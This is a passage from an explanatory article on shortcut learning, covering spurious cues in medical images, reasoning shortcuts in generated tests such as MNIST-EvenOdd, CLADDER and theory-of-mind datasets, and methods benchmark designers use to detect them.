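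The main change on images without patches was that the network answered "benign" more often. It was no better at telling the two kinds of lesion apart, which is consistent with the flat ISIC19 scores. Only the combined method raised the average, by about two points, but it also missed more cancers than the uncorrected network. That could make it a worse screening tool, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

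*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports a much larger improvement. With a version of its penalty that samples random changes to the marked pixels, accuracy on the worst group of ISIC images rose from 51.7% to 78.2%. The average over groups rose from 82.0% to 87.3%, so the gain in the weakest group outweighed any losses in the others. Worst-group accuracy is heavily affected by errors on benign lesions without patches, which overall accuracy can hide when a fall in one kind of mistake cancels out a rise in another.

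### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

In a study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, which should have been impossible. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a project of the US National Institutes of Health.

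The networks did better than chance. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer, but these figures may be AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. If they are accuracies, they are hard to interpret without the majority-class baseline.

The researchers attribute the models' ability to predict diet from knee X-rays to shortcuts. Popular Science quotes them as writing that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", though they also rule out "mere chance" as the explanation. The Dartmouth Health statement on the study mentions differences in X-ray equipment and the markers that clinical sites place on their images.

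In a related conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and medical outcomes also differed between centres. If beer drinking does too, a network that recognises the centre can predict it better than chance without using anything about the knee.

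The centre is probably not the only cue, since Dartmouth Health reports that a network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers had only marginal success in removing such cues, because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. Maps of the image regions behind a prediction did not expose the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use to describe AI, calls the maps from the study "spurious" and repeats the researchers' call for "extraordinary scrutiny" of such models.

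Some of the signal could still come from the patients' bodies. Age, sex and weight can affect a knee X-ray, and they may also be related to what people eat and drink. A network that estimated age and sex could then predict beer drinking in any hospital without detecting any effect of beer on the knee. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a network used this kind of correlation or one that depends on the equipment.

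The study is most relevant to research that claims to find new information in medical images. A score well above chance is not enough to support such a claim if networks can also predict beer drinking from knee images.

### How natural cues differ from planted ones

Nobody has a full list of the cues in a collection of medical images, unlike in a dataset where researchers planted a square as the cue. Even if a correction removes a marked cue, such as the coloured patches, a network can still rely on others, such as the dark corners in the skin images.

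Covering parts of an image to find the cues a network uses can miss some of them. *Mask of Truth* (2025) applied this method to several kinds of medical images. It found strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. For glaucoma detection from photographs of the eye, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut. The paper warns that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. A colour cast over a garment could be such a feature.

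Several natural cues can also point to the same answer. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, describes three kinds:

- markers and differences in appearance that reveal the hospital or ward
- signs of the patient's age, sex and body size
- medical devices such as pacemakers, tubes and lines

An X-ray from an intensive care unit might have a special marker, show several tubes and belong to an older patient. All three suggest serious illness, so the tubes and the patient's age still help predict the label if researchers hide the marker. This resembles the UrbanCars experiment, where networks relied more on one cue after researchers corrected for the other. But the UrbanCars researchers had added both cues themselves and could test each combination.

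Some cues also carry real medical information. *RoentMod* gives the example of an enlarged heart, which is more common in older adults. A network that estimates age from an X-ray can therefore improve its predictions, and a doctor would consider age too. Using age is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model predicts disease from everything in the image, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can recognise an enlarged heart. The publisher of a news article is a similar cue. Readers have good reason to trust some outlets more than others, but a benchmark for judging whether an article is true should not be solvable from the outlet alone.

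Even a medically meaningful cue can make a score misleading if it appears only after diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites networks that used chest drains as a sign of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so a patient with a drain probably has or recently had a pneumothorax, but someone has already diagnosed it. A network that relies on drains could score well on a benchmark and still miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

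## Generated reasoning tests that a simpler rule can solve

Designers can keep the habits of human writers and the quirks of particular hospitals out of a test by having a program write it. The program, called a generator, fills in templates with random numbers, names and relationships and works out the correct answer to each item, so nobody has to label the items by hand. Researchers can also generate new items that a model can't have memorised.

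A generator can produce items on which a simpler rule gives the same answers as the intended one, as in VSI-Bench's templated video questions. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the model must decide whether a + b is at least 10. The simpler rule ignores b and checks whether a is at least 5. If a generator draws both numbers evenly from 0 to 9, the two rules agree on 75 of the 100 possible pairs, while always answering "no" is right for 55. If the generator happened to leave out the 25 pairs on which the rules disagree, no item could distinguish them.

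### Sixteen pairs of digits

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced a dataset with this problem, MNIST-EvenOdd, and Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, made it harder. Each item shows two handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The training set contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, list them as eight sums, which make 16 pairs when both orders count. (Their list gives one sum as 7 + 9 = 10, a misprint for 1 + 9 = 10.)

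| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The neuro-symbolic models in these experiments use a neural network to identify the digit in each image and a fixed program to add the two digits. The network just has to learn to recognize digits, but the training labels give only the sums.

Let r(d) be the number that the network reads when it sees the digit d. To get all the even sums right, its readings must satisfy

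r(0) + r(6) = 6
r(2) + r(8) = 10
r(4) + r(6) = 10
r(4) + r(8) = 12

There are four equations and five unknowns, so one reading is free. If r(0) = u, the first equation gives r(6) = 6 − u, the third gives r(4) = 4 + u, the fourth gives r(8) = 8 − u, and the second gives r(2) = 2 + u. The correct reading has u = 0, but other values of u also satisfy the equations. The odd digits work the same way with a second free number, v: r(1) = 1 + v, r(3) = 3 + v, r(5) = 5 − v, r(7) = 7 − v and r(9) = 9 − v.

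Setting both u and v to 5 gives a network that misreads every digit:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The network reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, which add up to 6, and 3 and 9 as 8 and 4, which add up to 12. The other six sums are also correct. Every training pair combines a digit from 0 to 4, which the network reads as five too high, with a digit from 5 to 9, which it reads as five too low, so the errors cancel.

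The errors don't cancel for 2 and 3, which the network reads as 7 and 8, so it answers 15 instead of 5. It would still score 100% on a test set with the same 16 pairs as the training set. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a second test set of 5,040 items with the sums missing from training. If the 84 missing pairs are equally common there, this network would score about 40%, because 34 of them also combine a low digit with a high one, so the errors cancel.

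### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato and colleagues count 49 solutions. There are seven ways to split 6 into two whole numbers, from 0 + 6 to 6 + 0, and each split determines the other readings in its column. The two columns share no digits, so any solution for one can go with any solution for the other, which gives 7 × 7 = 49.

This total includes the correct reading, so it is one more than the number of shortcuts, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe it as the number of shortcuts. One of the seven solutions in each column also requires the network to read a digit as 10. For example, if r(0) = 6, then r(4) has to be 10. A network that can output only 0 to 9 has six solutions per column and 36 in total, of which 35 are wrong.

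The count is for a network that reads each image separately and always reads a given digit the same way. A network that processed both images together could read a 4 differently depending on the other digit, which would allow many more solutions.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces wrong readings like these to symmetries, changes that leave every constraint satisfied. In MNIST-EvenOdd, raising the low digits and lowering the high ones by the same amount is a symmetry. Adding the single pair 0 + 1 = 1 to the training set would break it, because u + 1 + v would then have to equal 1. Neither u nor v can be negative without pushing a reading outside 0 to 9, so both would have to be zero, and all 35 wrong readings would fail.

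Sums of a digit with itself also help. Marconato and colleagues point out that r(d) + r(d) = 2d determines the digit, so in the full version of the task, which has all 100 pairs, a network that reads the images separately cannot misread a digit and still get every sum right. A few such sums may not be enough. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a smaller variant with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1, but a network could still read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

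### One labelled image per digit

Training often leads to a wrong reading of the digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained four neuro-symbolic systems on the sums alone, and none read more than 13% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Their remedy uses one labelled image of each digit. The network turns every image into an embedding, and the embedding of the labelled 6, for instance, serves as the prototype for 6. To read a new image, the system compares its embedding z with each prototype p:

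probability of digit d = exp(−‖z − p_d‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − p_k‖²)

The closest prototype gets the highest probability. The system uses these probabilities throughout training, so whenever it gets a sum wrong, the correction also depends on which labelled digit the image resembles.

| System | Sums only | Pretrained on labelled images | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 51% | 95% |
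| Semantic Loss | 8% | 52% | 98% |
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 64% | 97% |
| CCN+ | 3% | 33% | 96% |

(Each figure is the share of digits read correctly.)

Pretraining also used the labelled images, along with more than 150 altered copies of them, but worked much less well. The later training on sums can pull an ordinary network away from what it learned from the labels.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested three older remedies on the first three systems, scoring them by the average F1 over the ten digits. One was to label every 4 and 9 in the training set. In theory this should be enough, because r(4) = 4 forces u to be 0 and r(9) = 9 forces v to be 0, but F1 was between 0.01 and 0.22. Evidently, training can miss the right solution even when the wrong ones are ruled out in theory, so adding the pair 0 + 1 may not work either.

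Another remedy trains the system to redraw the images from its readings, which should force it to give each digit a different reading. Only two of the 36 solutions do that, the correct one and the worked example above, so one wrong solution remains possible. With this remedy, F1 was no higher than 0.07. Adding an entropy term, which encourages the network to use the whole range of readings, gave an F1 of 0.55 on one system and 0.01 on the other two. All three remedies together brought two systems to at least 0.95 but left the third at 0.35.

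The prototypes were less reliable in a later test. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, retrained the Semantic Loss version ten times and tested it on pairs of one even and one odd digit, which never appear in training. It classified 85.4% of the digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, and got 73.8% of the sums right. They attribute the large variation to runs that still ended in a shortcut.

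Their own method also starts from one labelled image per digit. For each training item, it takes the digit pairs that add up to the label, scores them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best matches. The network classified 96.4% of the digits correctly and got 93.0% of the sums right. Without the labelled images, a similar search through possible pairs classified only about 27% of the digits correctly, so the improvement depends on the labels as well as the search.

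### Causal questions and two probabilities

MNIST-EvenOdd has few enough items to list every solution. Programs that generate reasoning tests for language models are far more complicated, and their designers may not notice that a simpler rule also solves the test. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found several such rules in CLADDER (Jin and colleagues, 2023), a widely used generator of questions about cause and effect.

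CLADDER generates each short text and its yes-or-no question from one of ten question types, a causal graph (a diagram of which factors influence which) and a set of probabilities. It computes the answer using the formal theory of causation. Many questions are about whether doing one thing will make another more likely.

Comparing people who did something with people who didn't doesn't always show what effect it had. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severe cases. Among severe cases, 40% of patients recover with the drug and 30% without it, and among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. If 80% of the treated patients are severe cases but only 20% of the untreated ones are, the overall recovery rates are 50% with the drug and 70% without it. The drug appears harmful even though it helps both groups. Causal reasoning requires knowing when to correct for a factor like severity.

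CLADDER's questions rarely require that correction. In two of the ten question types, some questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but a model can get almost every answer right by comparing the first two and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

Other answers depend only on the wording of the question. Some questions are about collider bias, a misleading correlation that appears when researchers select cases by a shared effect of two causes. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether one cause does not affect the other. The generator calculates a correlation and prints it in the question but never uses it to determine the answer.

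Earlier checks had missed these rules. Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words and saw almost no change in scores, but a rule based on the order of the probabilities would still work after that change. Another audit, which looked for surface features of the language, rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least vulnerable to shortcuts.

### How much of the score the rules explain

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on surface features such as question length, the question's first, second and last probabilities, and phrases like "more likely". The forest was right 87% of the time in cross-validation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% when it answered immediately and 94% when it could reason first.

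Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open language models on published CLADDER questions and tested them on the new ones. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, above 80% after 2,000 training examples, and above 94% after 16,000. As with VSI-Bench, generating new questions did not stop models trained on the same generator's output from scoring well. The scores don't show which rules the models learned. Clarke and colleagues argue that if the models had been learning to reason about causation, the 32-billion-parameter model would have improved faster than the 3-billion one. All four improved at about the same rate, but that is only indirect evidence.

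Deleting parts of the questions gives a better idea of which information existing models use. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A few questions, such as those about collider bias, can properly be answered without numbers, but these make up only 4% of the set and would raise a guesser's score by about two points. The models could also have filled in some missing details from common sense, since the questions use familiar stories.

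Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data in their training sets, but their results only partly support this. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, the random forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, so its shortcuts can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% after reasoning. The researchers also can't check what data the commercial models were trained on.

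Results on a second benchmark, CounterBench, are harder to interpret. It has similar questions from an independent source, and every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, which is chance level. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLADDER doesn't generalize. But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the benchmark apparently has some of the same surface cues as CLADDER, and the commercial models weren't using them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did equally badly, which is odd. Something about CounterBench's wording or labels might be responsible.

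Clarke and colleagues did not repair the generator, so there are no scores from a corrected CLADDER. They suggest three options: make a generator realistic enough that its patterns also hold in the world, which they consider unlikely to work; keep the generator and its data secret; or always report the score of a simple model trained on the same data. The third would not remove the shortcuts, but it would have shown users of CLADDER that a model can score 87% without causal reasoning.

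### Where a character thinks the object is

Generated stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's beliefs and intentions, have a similar weakness. In a typical story, characters enter a room, move an object and leave, and the model must say where one of them thinks the object is. Harder questions are about what one character thinks another believes, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the keys are?"

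Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, became suspicious of Hi-ToM, a benchmark of such stories, when a model they had trained on it did better on the most deeply nested questions than on the simple ones. They found a rule that ignores the nesting and gives the object's location when the outermost character (Anna, in the question about Anna and Ben) left. This rule correctly answers 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of those with three or four levels of belief.

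A story where the rule fails is easy to write. Suppose the keys are in a drawer when Ben leaves, and Anna watches someone move them to a shelf before she leaves too. Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are in the drawer, but the rule gives the shelf as the answer. Hi-ToM evidently contains very few stories like this.

The researchers then audited eight theory-of-mind datasets. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules, turned each rule into a program, and counted it as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points above both guessing and the majority baseline. They also checked whether features such as option length predicted the answer. Four of the eight datasets failed the audit. Questions that only require keeping track of who saw what were more vulnerable to shortcuts than questions about intentions.

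### Training on stories with a shortcut

To see what models learn from such data, Zhong and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM, another of the four datasets that failed. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers, and two kinds of reinforcement learning, which reward it for correct answers. In one kind, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They tested all the models on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM, whose nested questions are harder.

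| Training | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

After training, scores on the familiar test, ExploreToM, rose by 32 to 47 points, while scores on Hi-ToM fell by 6 to 10. A developer who looked only at ExploreToM would conclude that training had nearly solved the problem.

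Hi-ToM is an awkward second test because it has its own shortcut, so a high score would prove little. A low score is still informative, since a model could do well either by reasoning about beliefs or by using the rule about the outermost character, and the trained models had learned neither. Some of the drop might come from differences in style between the two datasets, but a shortcut that works only on ExploreToM would produce the same result.

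Zhong and colleagues also argue that shortcuts hide real differences between models and between training methods. On ExploreToM, the 3B model matched the 7B model, and reinforcement learning with reasoning came last, although it came first on cleaner data. However, every score was between 93% and 97%, which left little room for differences to show.

Their remedy was to train on the four datasets that had passed the audit. On one of them, OpenToM, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 83.1% with supervised training and to 89.1% with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. Without the written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7%. Models trained this way also improved on other datasets, whereas models trained on ExploreToM got worse on them. The four datasets may still contain weaker cues, because the audit would have passed a dataset even if a rule beat the baseline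 by 19 points.

### Information that the answers leave out

In all three cases, as in the fake-news corpus, several rules answer the training items correctly, so rewarding correct final answers can't favour the intended rule. Asking for written reasoning didn't solve this on ExploreToM, because the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout of the response. The remedies that worked best added information that the original answers left out, such as a labelled image of each digit or stories where the known simple rules fail.

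The method that Cao and colleagues propose also depends on extra information, in this case a separate validation set that follows only the intended rule. They trained a small language model, with 3.2 million parameters, on generated tasks in which 70% of the examples followed a simpler rule, such as checking only whether *a* is at least 5. During training, the method compares the weight changes each example would produce with the changes that would improve the validation score. When the two point in different directions, it counts the example less and removes part of its effect.

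On test items where the two rules for the addition task disagree, ordinary training scored 3.2% and the paper's method scored 95.8%. Over three such tasks, the average rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. Much of this improvement depends on the validation set, which provides evidence of the rule the designers intended. As in the Fashion-MNIST patch task, a validation set with the same shortcut as the training set would not help.

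## How benchmark designers detect shortcuts

Most repairs work only if the designer already knows which cue to remove. Whether a shortcut can solve the dataset is a separate question from whether a particular model uses that shortcut. For example, CounterBench contained enough surface cues for a random forest to score well, but the commercial models weren't using them.

| Method | Examines | Question | Access needed | What it misses |
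|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature test | Data | Does one word or object predict the label by itself? | Items and labels | Combinations of features |
| Partial-input baseline | Data | Can a model trained on part of each item predict the label? | Items and labels | Cues that involve the missing part |
| Test-set Stress-Test | Data | How much can a text-only model learn from the other test questions? | Test items and labels | Cues in the images or video |
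| Weak-model check | Data | Does a model too simple for the intended solution score well? | Items and labels | Cues too complex for the weak model |
| Randomised test set | Model | How far does accuracy fall when a known cue carries no information? | A way to change the cue, and the model's answers | Every other cue |
| Contrast set | Model | Does the model's answer change when the correct answer does? | Expert editors, and the model's answers | Which cue caused a failure |
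| Attribution map | Model | Which parts of the input affected the output most? | Usually the model's internals | Invisible and rare cues |
| Patch-based proxy | Model | Do small image regions that mislead a simpler model also mislead this one? | Training images with labelled regions, and the model's answers | Cues spread over the whole image |
| Early-commitment check | Model | Does the model settle on an answer before its reasoning supports one? | Probabilities of the model's next words | Models that answer without written reasoning |

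### Testing one feature at a time

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) assume that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, since the writer might be sarcastic. This standard is strict, and Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to a program that only has to sort reviews.

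Their test compares how often a feature occurs with a label to how often it would do so by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is how many of these deviations separate p̂ from p₀.

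In CV-Bench, books are the closer of two objects in 60 of 64 questions, so p̂ = 0.9375. With two objects, p₀ = 0.5, which gives

z = (0.9375 − 0.5) / √(0.25/64) = 0.4375/0.0625 = 7

A deviation this large would occur by chance far less often than once in a billion tests. For bookcases, the other object is closer in all 42 questions, and z is about 6.5.

A designer who tests many features needs a higher cutoff for z. At the usual 1% level the cutoff is 2.33, and about one harmless feature in a hundred will exceed it by luck. With 100 kinds of object, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests. For 100 tests this gives 0.01%, which raises the cutoff to 3.72, and books and bookcases both still exceed it. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, where an uncorrected test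 would flag about 280 harmless ones. Their corrected cutoff is about 5.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which may not hold if several questions use the same image. This seems to matter little in CV-Bench. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest on features of the text, and it scored 56.1% when they split the questions at random and 55.7% when they kept all questions about an image together. Chance was 41.8%.

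The test can detect slight biases in common words because, for a given bias, z increases with n, the number of times the word occurs. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label about 57% of the time to exceed the cutoff, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which a ranking by pointwise mutual information would place far below rare words with stronger biases.

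These slight biases can affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, single words with no other text. It gave "entailment" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. But one-word inputs are unnatural, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the model treats whole sentences.

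A high z means only that a cue's bias is unlikely to be luck, not that a model can gain many points by using the cue. The same bias is easier to detect in a larger dataset. A random sample of about a quarter of SNLI had far fewer flagged words than the full dataset, so the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare benchmarks of different sizes. The test also misses cues that work only in combination, such as the pairs of code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI.

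### Training a model that should fail

A designer can check for combinations of cues that predict the answer, without listing them, by training a model too simple to learn the intended solution. If the simple model scores almost as well as a strong one, the data may contain an easy cue.

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained a weak model and a deep network on handwritten digits whose colours indicated the label. The deep network, ResNet-56, reached 99.9% accuracy. The weak model, softmax regression, only computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class, yet it scored just 2.9 points lower. The small gap suggested that the data contained a shortcut, and the deep network's accuracy did fall to 38.4% on digits without the colours.

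They got a similar result on photographs with an added texture cue. The weak model scored 70.1% and the strong one 88.0%, but without the cue their scores fell to 8.5% and 41.4%.

The difference between the two models can also be small when the dataset has no shortcut. On ordinary Fashion-MNIST, where nobody had planted a cue, a one-layer network scored only 2.6 points below the best classifier, a smaller difference than on the coloured digits. The check is therefore informative only if the designer has good reason to think that the weak model cannot learn the intended solution.

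The weak model can also help find the items that contain a cue. Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and drew a short red or blue line in the corner of 30% of the images. Using the weak model's confidence in the correct label, they could tell whether an image had a line 91.5% of the time. Using a large network's confidence, they were right only 70.0% of the time, the same as always answering "no line", probably because it had learned nearly every training image.

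This use requires some items that lack the cue, so it would not work on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, where every image has a square. Weak models also miss cues that are hard to extract, even if a stronger model can use them.

### Editing items so that the answer changes

Designers can test a model directly with a contrast set, a group of test items with small edits that usually change the correct answer. For each of the ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew the dataset well to make these edits.

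One task was to decide which word a phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" modifies "demanded". A program that always attaches the "with" phrase to "talks" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

The table gives results for five of the datasets. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

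| Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Statements about pairs of photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(DROP's first two scores are F1, and the other figures are percentages.)

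The edited items' difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the drop in models' scores. On four of the ten datasets, researchers who had not written the edits answered both versions, and they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited one.

Consistency is harder to interpret than accuracy because it falls as sets get larger. NLVR2 has about two edits per original. If a model's errors were independent, its consistency would be about 0.764 × 0.611², or 29%, so the actual 30.1% reveals little beyond the fall in accuracy. Each phrase-attachment set is a single pair, for which independent errors would give a consistency of about 30%. The parser reached only 17.3%, which suggests that it often attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences.

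A contrast set can leave a cue in place. In the IMDb set, editors turned negative film reviews into positive ones by replacing unfavourable words with favourable ones such as "perfect" and "hilarious". Gardner and colleagues later applied their single-word test and found that words predicted the label in the edited reviews much as they had in the originals. A model that only counted favourable words could therefore do well on both. But in BoolQ, the edits removed most of the single-word cues.

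Contrast sets are also slow to make. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take 17 to 50 hours, but each phrase-attachment item took 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while editing, because the items would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also warn that only failures are conclusive, since a model that passes might fail on edits that nobody made.

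### When attribution maps mislead

Explanation maps, also called attribution maps, may highlight features that have nothing to do with what the model learned, which makes them less reliable for finding unknown cues.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on matched data and 0.79 when the watermark carried no information. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 0.89 on both.

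All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, they should have highlighted it mainly in the first group. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while the training data explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to conspicuous shapes.

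People can also fail to notice a shortcut that a network uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. They first checked that each network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. More than 85% of the answers had to switch to the class with the cue. This is a good way to establish that a model uses a cue, but only if the researcher already suspects that cue.

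They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told about possible cues. For those who had been told, only the explanation based on named concepts helped, and only when the cue was visible.

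Rare cues are easy to miss because they appear in few of the examples a person inspects. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) took a set of film reviews and deleted every negative training review that contained "movie". The trained model's accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, about chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contain it, so someone who inspects 50 random maps will see the cue in fewer than two of them on average, and may not recognise the pattern.

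*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the highlighting from many saliency maps by type of image region, which can reveal a cue that changes position between images or has little effect on accuracy. Someone still has to recognise the region as irrelevant, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray through features that people can't see.

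Maps of which inputs drive a prediction are more useful when researchers can compare them with a normal case. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much of a prediction comes from the image and how much from the text. In one test, a planted marker raised the image's share from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged shortcuts by looking for unusual shares. It found every shortcut in the images and 73.8% of those in the text, with no false alarms, although each group had at most 15 inputs.

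*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how strongly models relied on a planted shortcut. As the models' accuracy on clean data fell, its method gave less importance to the real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of the three versions of an older method showed this relationship reliably on both datasets.

An unusual map is a reason to change the suspected cue and measure the effect on accuracy. The map alone doesn't show that the dataset has a shortcut or that the model uses one.

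### Finding misleading patches with a simpler network

Many attribution methods need access to a model's internals, which a designer often doesn't have. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) searched for cues in a simpler network and then tried them on the target model.

Their simpler network, a BagNet, scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so it is always clear which patches produced the answer. They used street scenes and the question of whether there was a car:

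1. Train the BagNet on the same images as the target model.
2. Find the 1% of patches that count most strongly towards "car", and keep those that contain no part of a car. Many of these showed buildings, plants or rubbish bins.
3. Copy each patch to 198 positions in its image, one at a time, and record how often the target model wrongly answers "car".

The target model, a ResNet-50, was 97.5% accurate on the ordinary test. On the images without cars chosen for the experiment, it wrongly answered "car" for 10% before the patches were moved around and 20% afterwards.

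Pasting anything into a photograph creates unnatural edges, so the researchers compared their selected patches with others. The selected patches fooled the target model in an average of 20.6 positions per image, compared with 11.9 for random patches of street scenery without cars. Shuffling the pixels inside the selected patches lowered their average to 5.3. The content of the patches therefore matters, but the random patches still produced more than half of the effect.

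The last step provides direct evidence about the target model because it changes the input and records that model's answers. The search can find only cues that the BagNet has also learned and that fit inside a patch, here 17×17 pixels, so it would miss a relation between distant objects. It also requires labels for every region of the image, so that a program can check whether a patch contains a car.

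### How early a model commits to its answer

Models that write out their reasoning provide another kind of evidence. A model that takes its answer from a cue may settle on that answer before it has reasoned through the problem. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to measure this.

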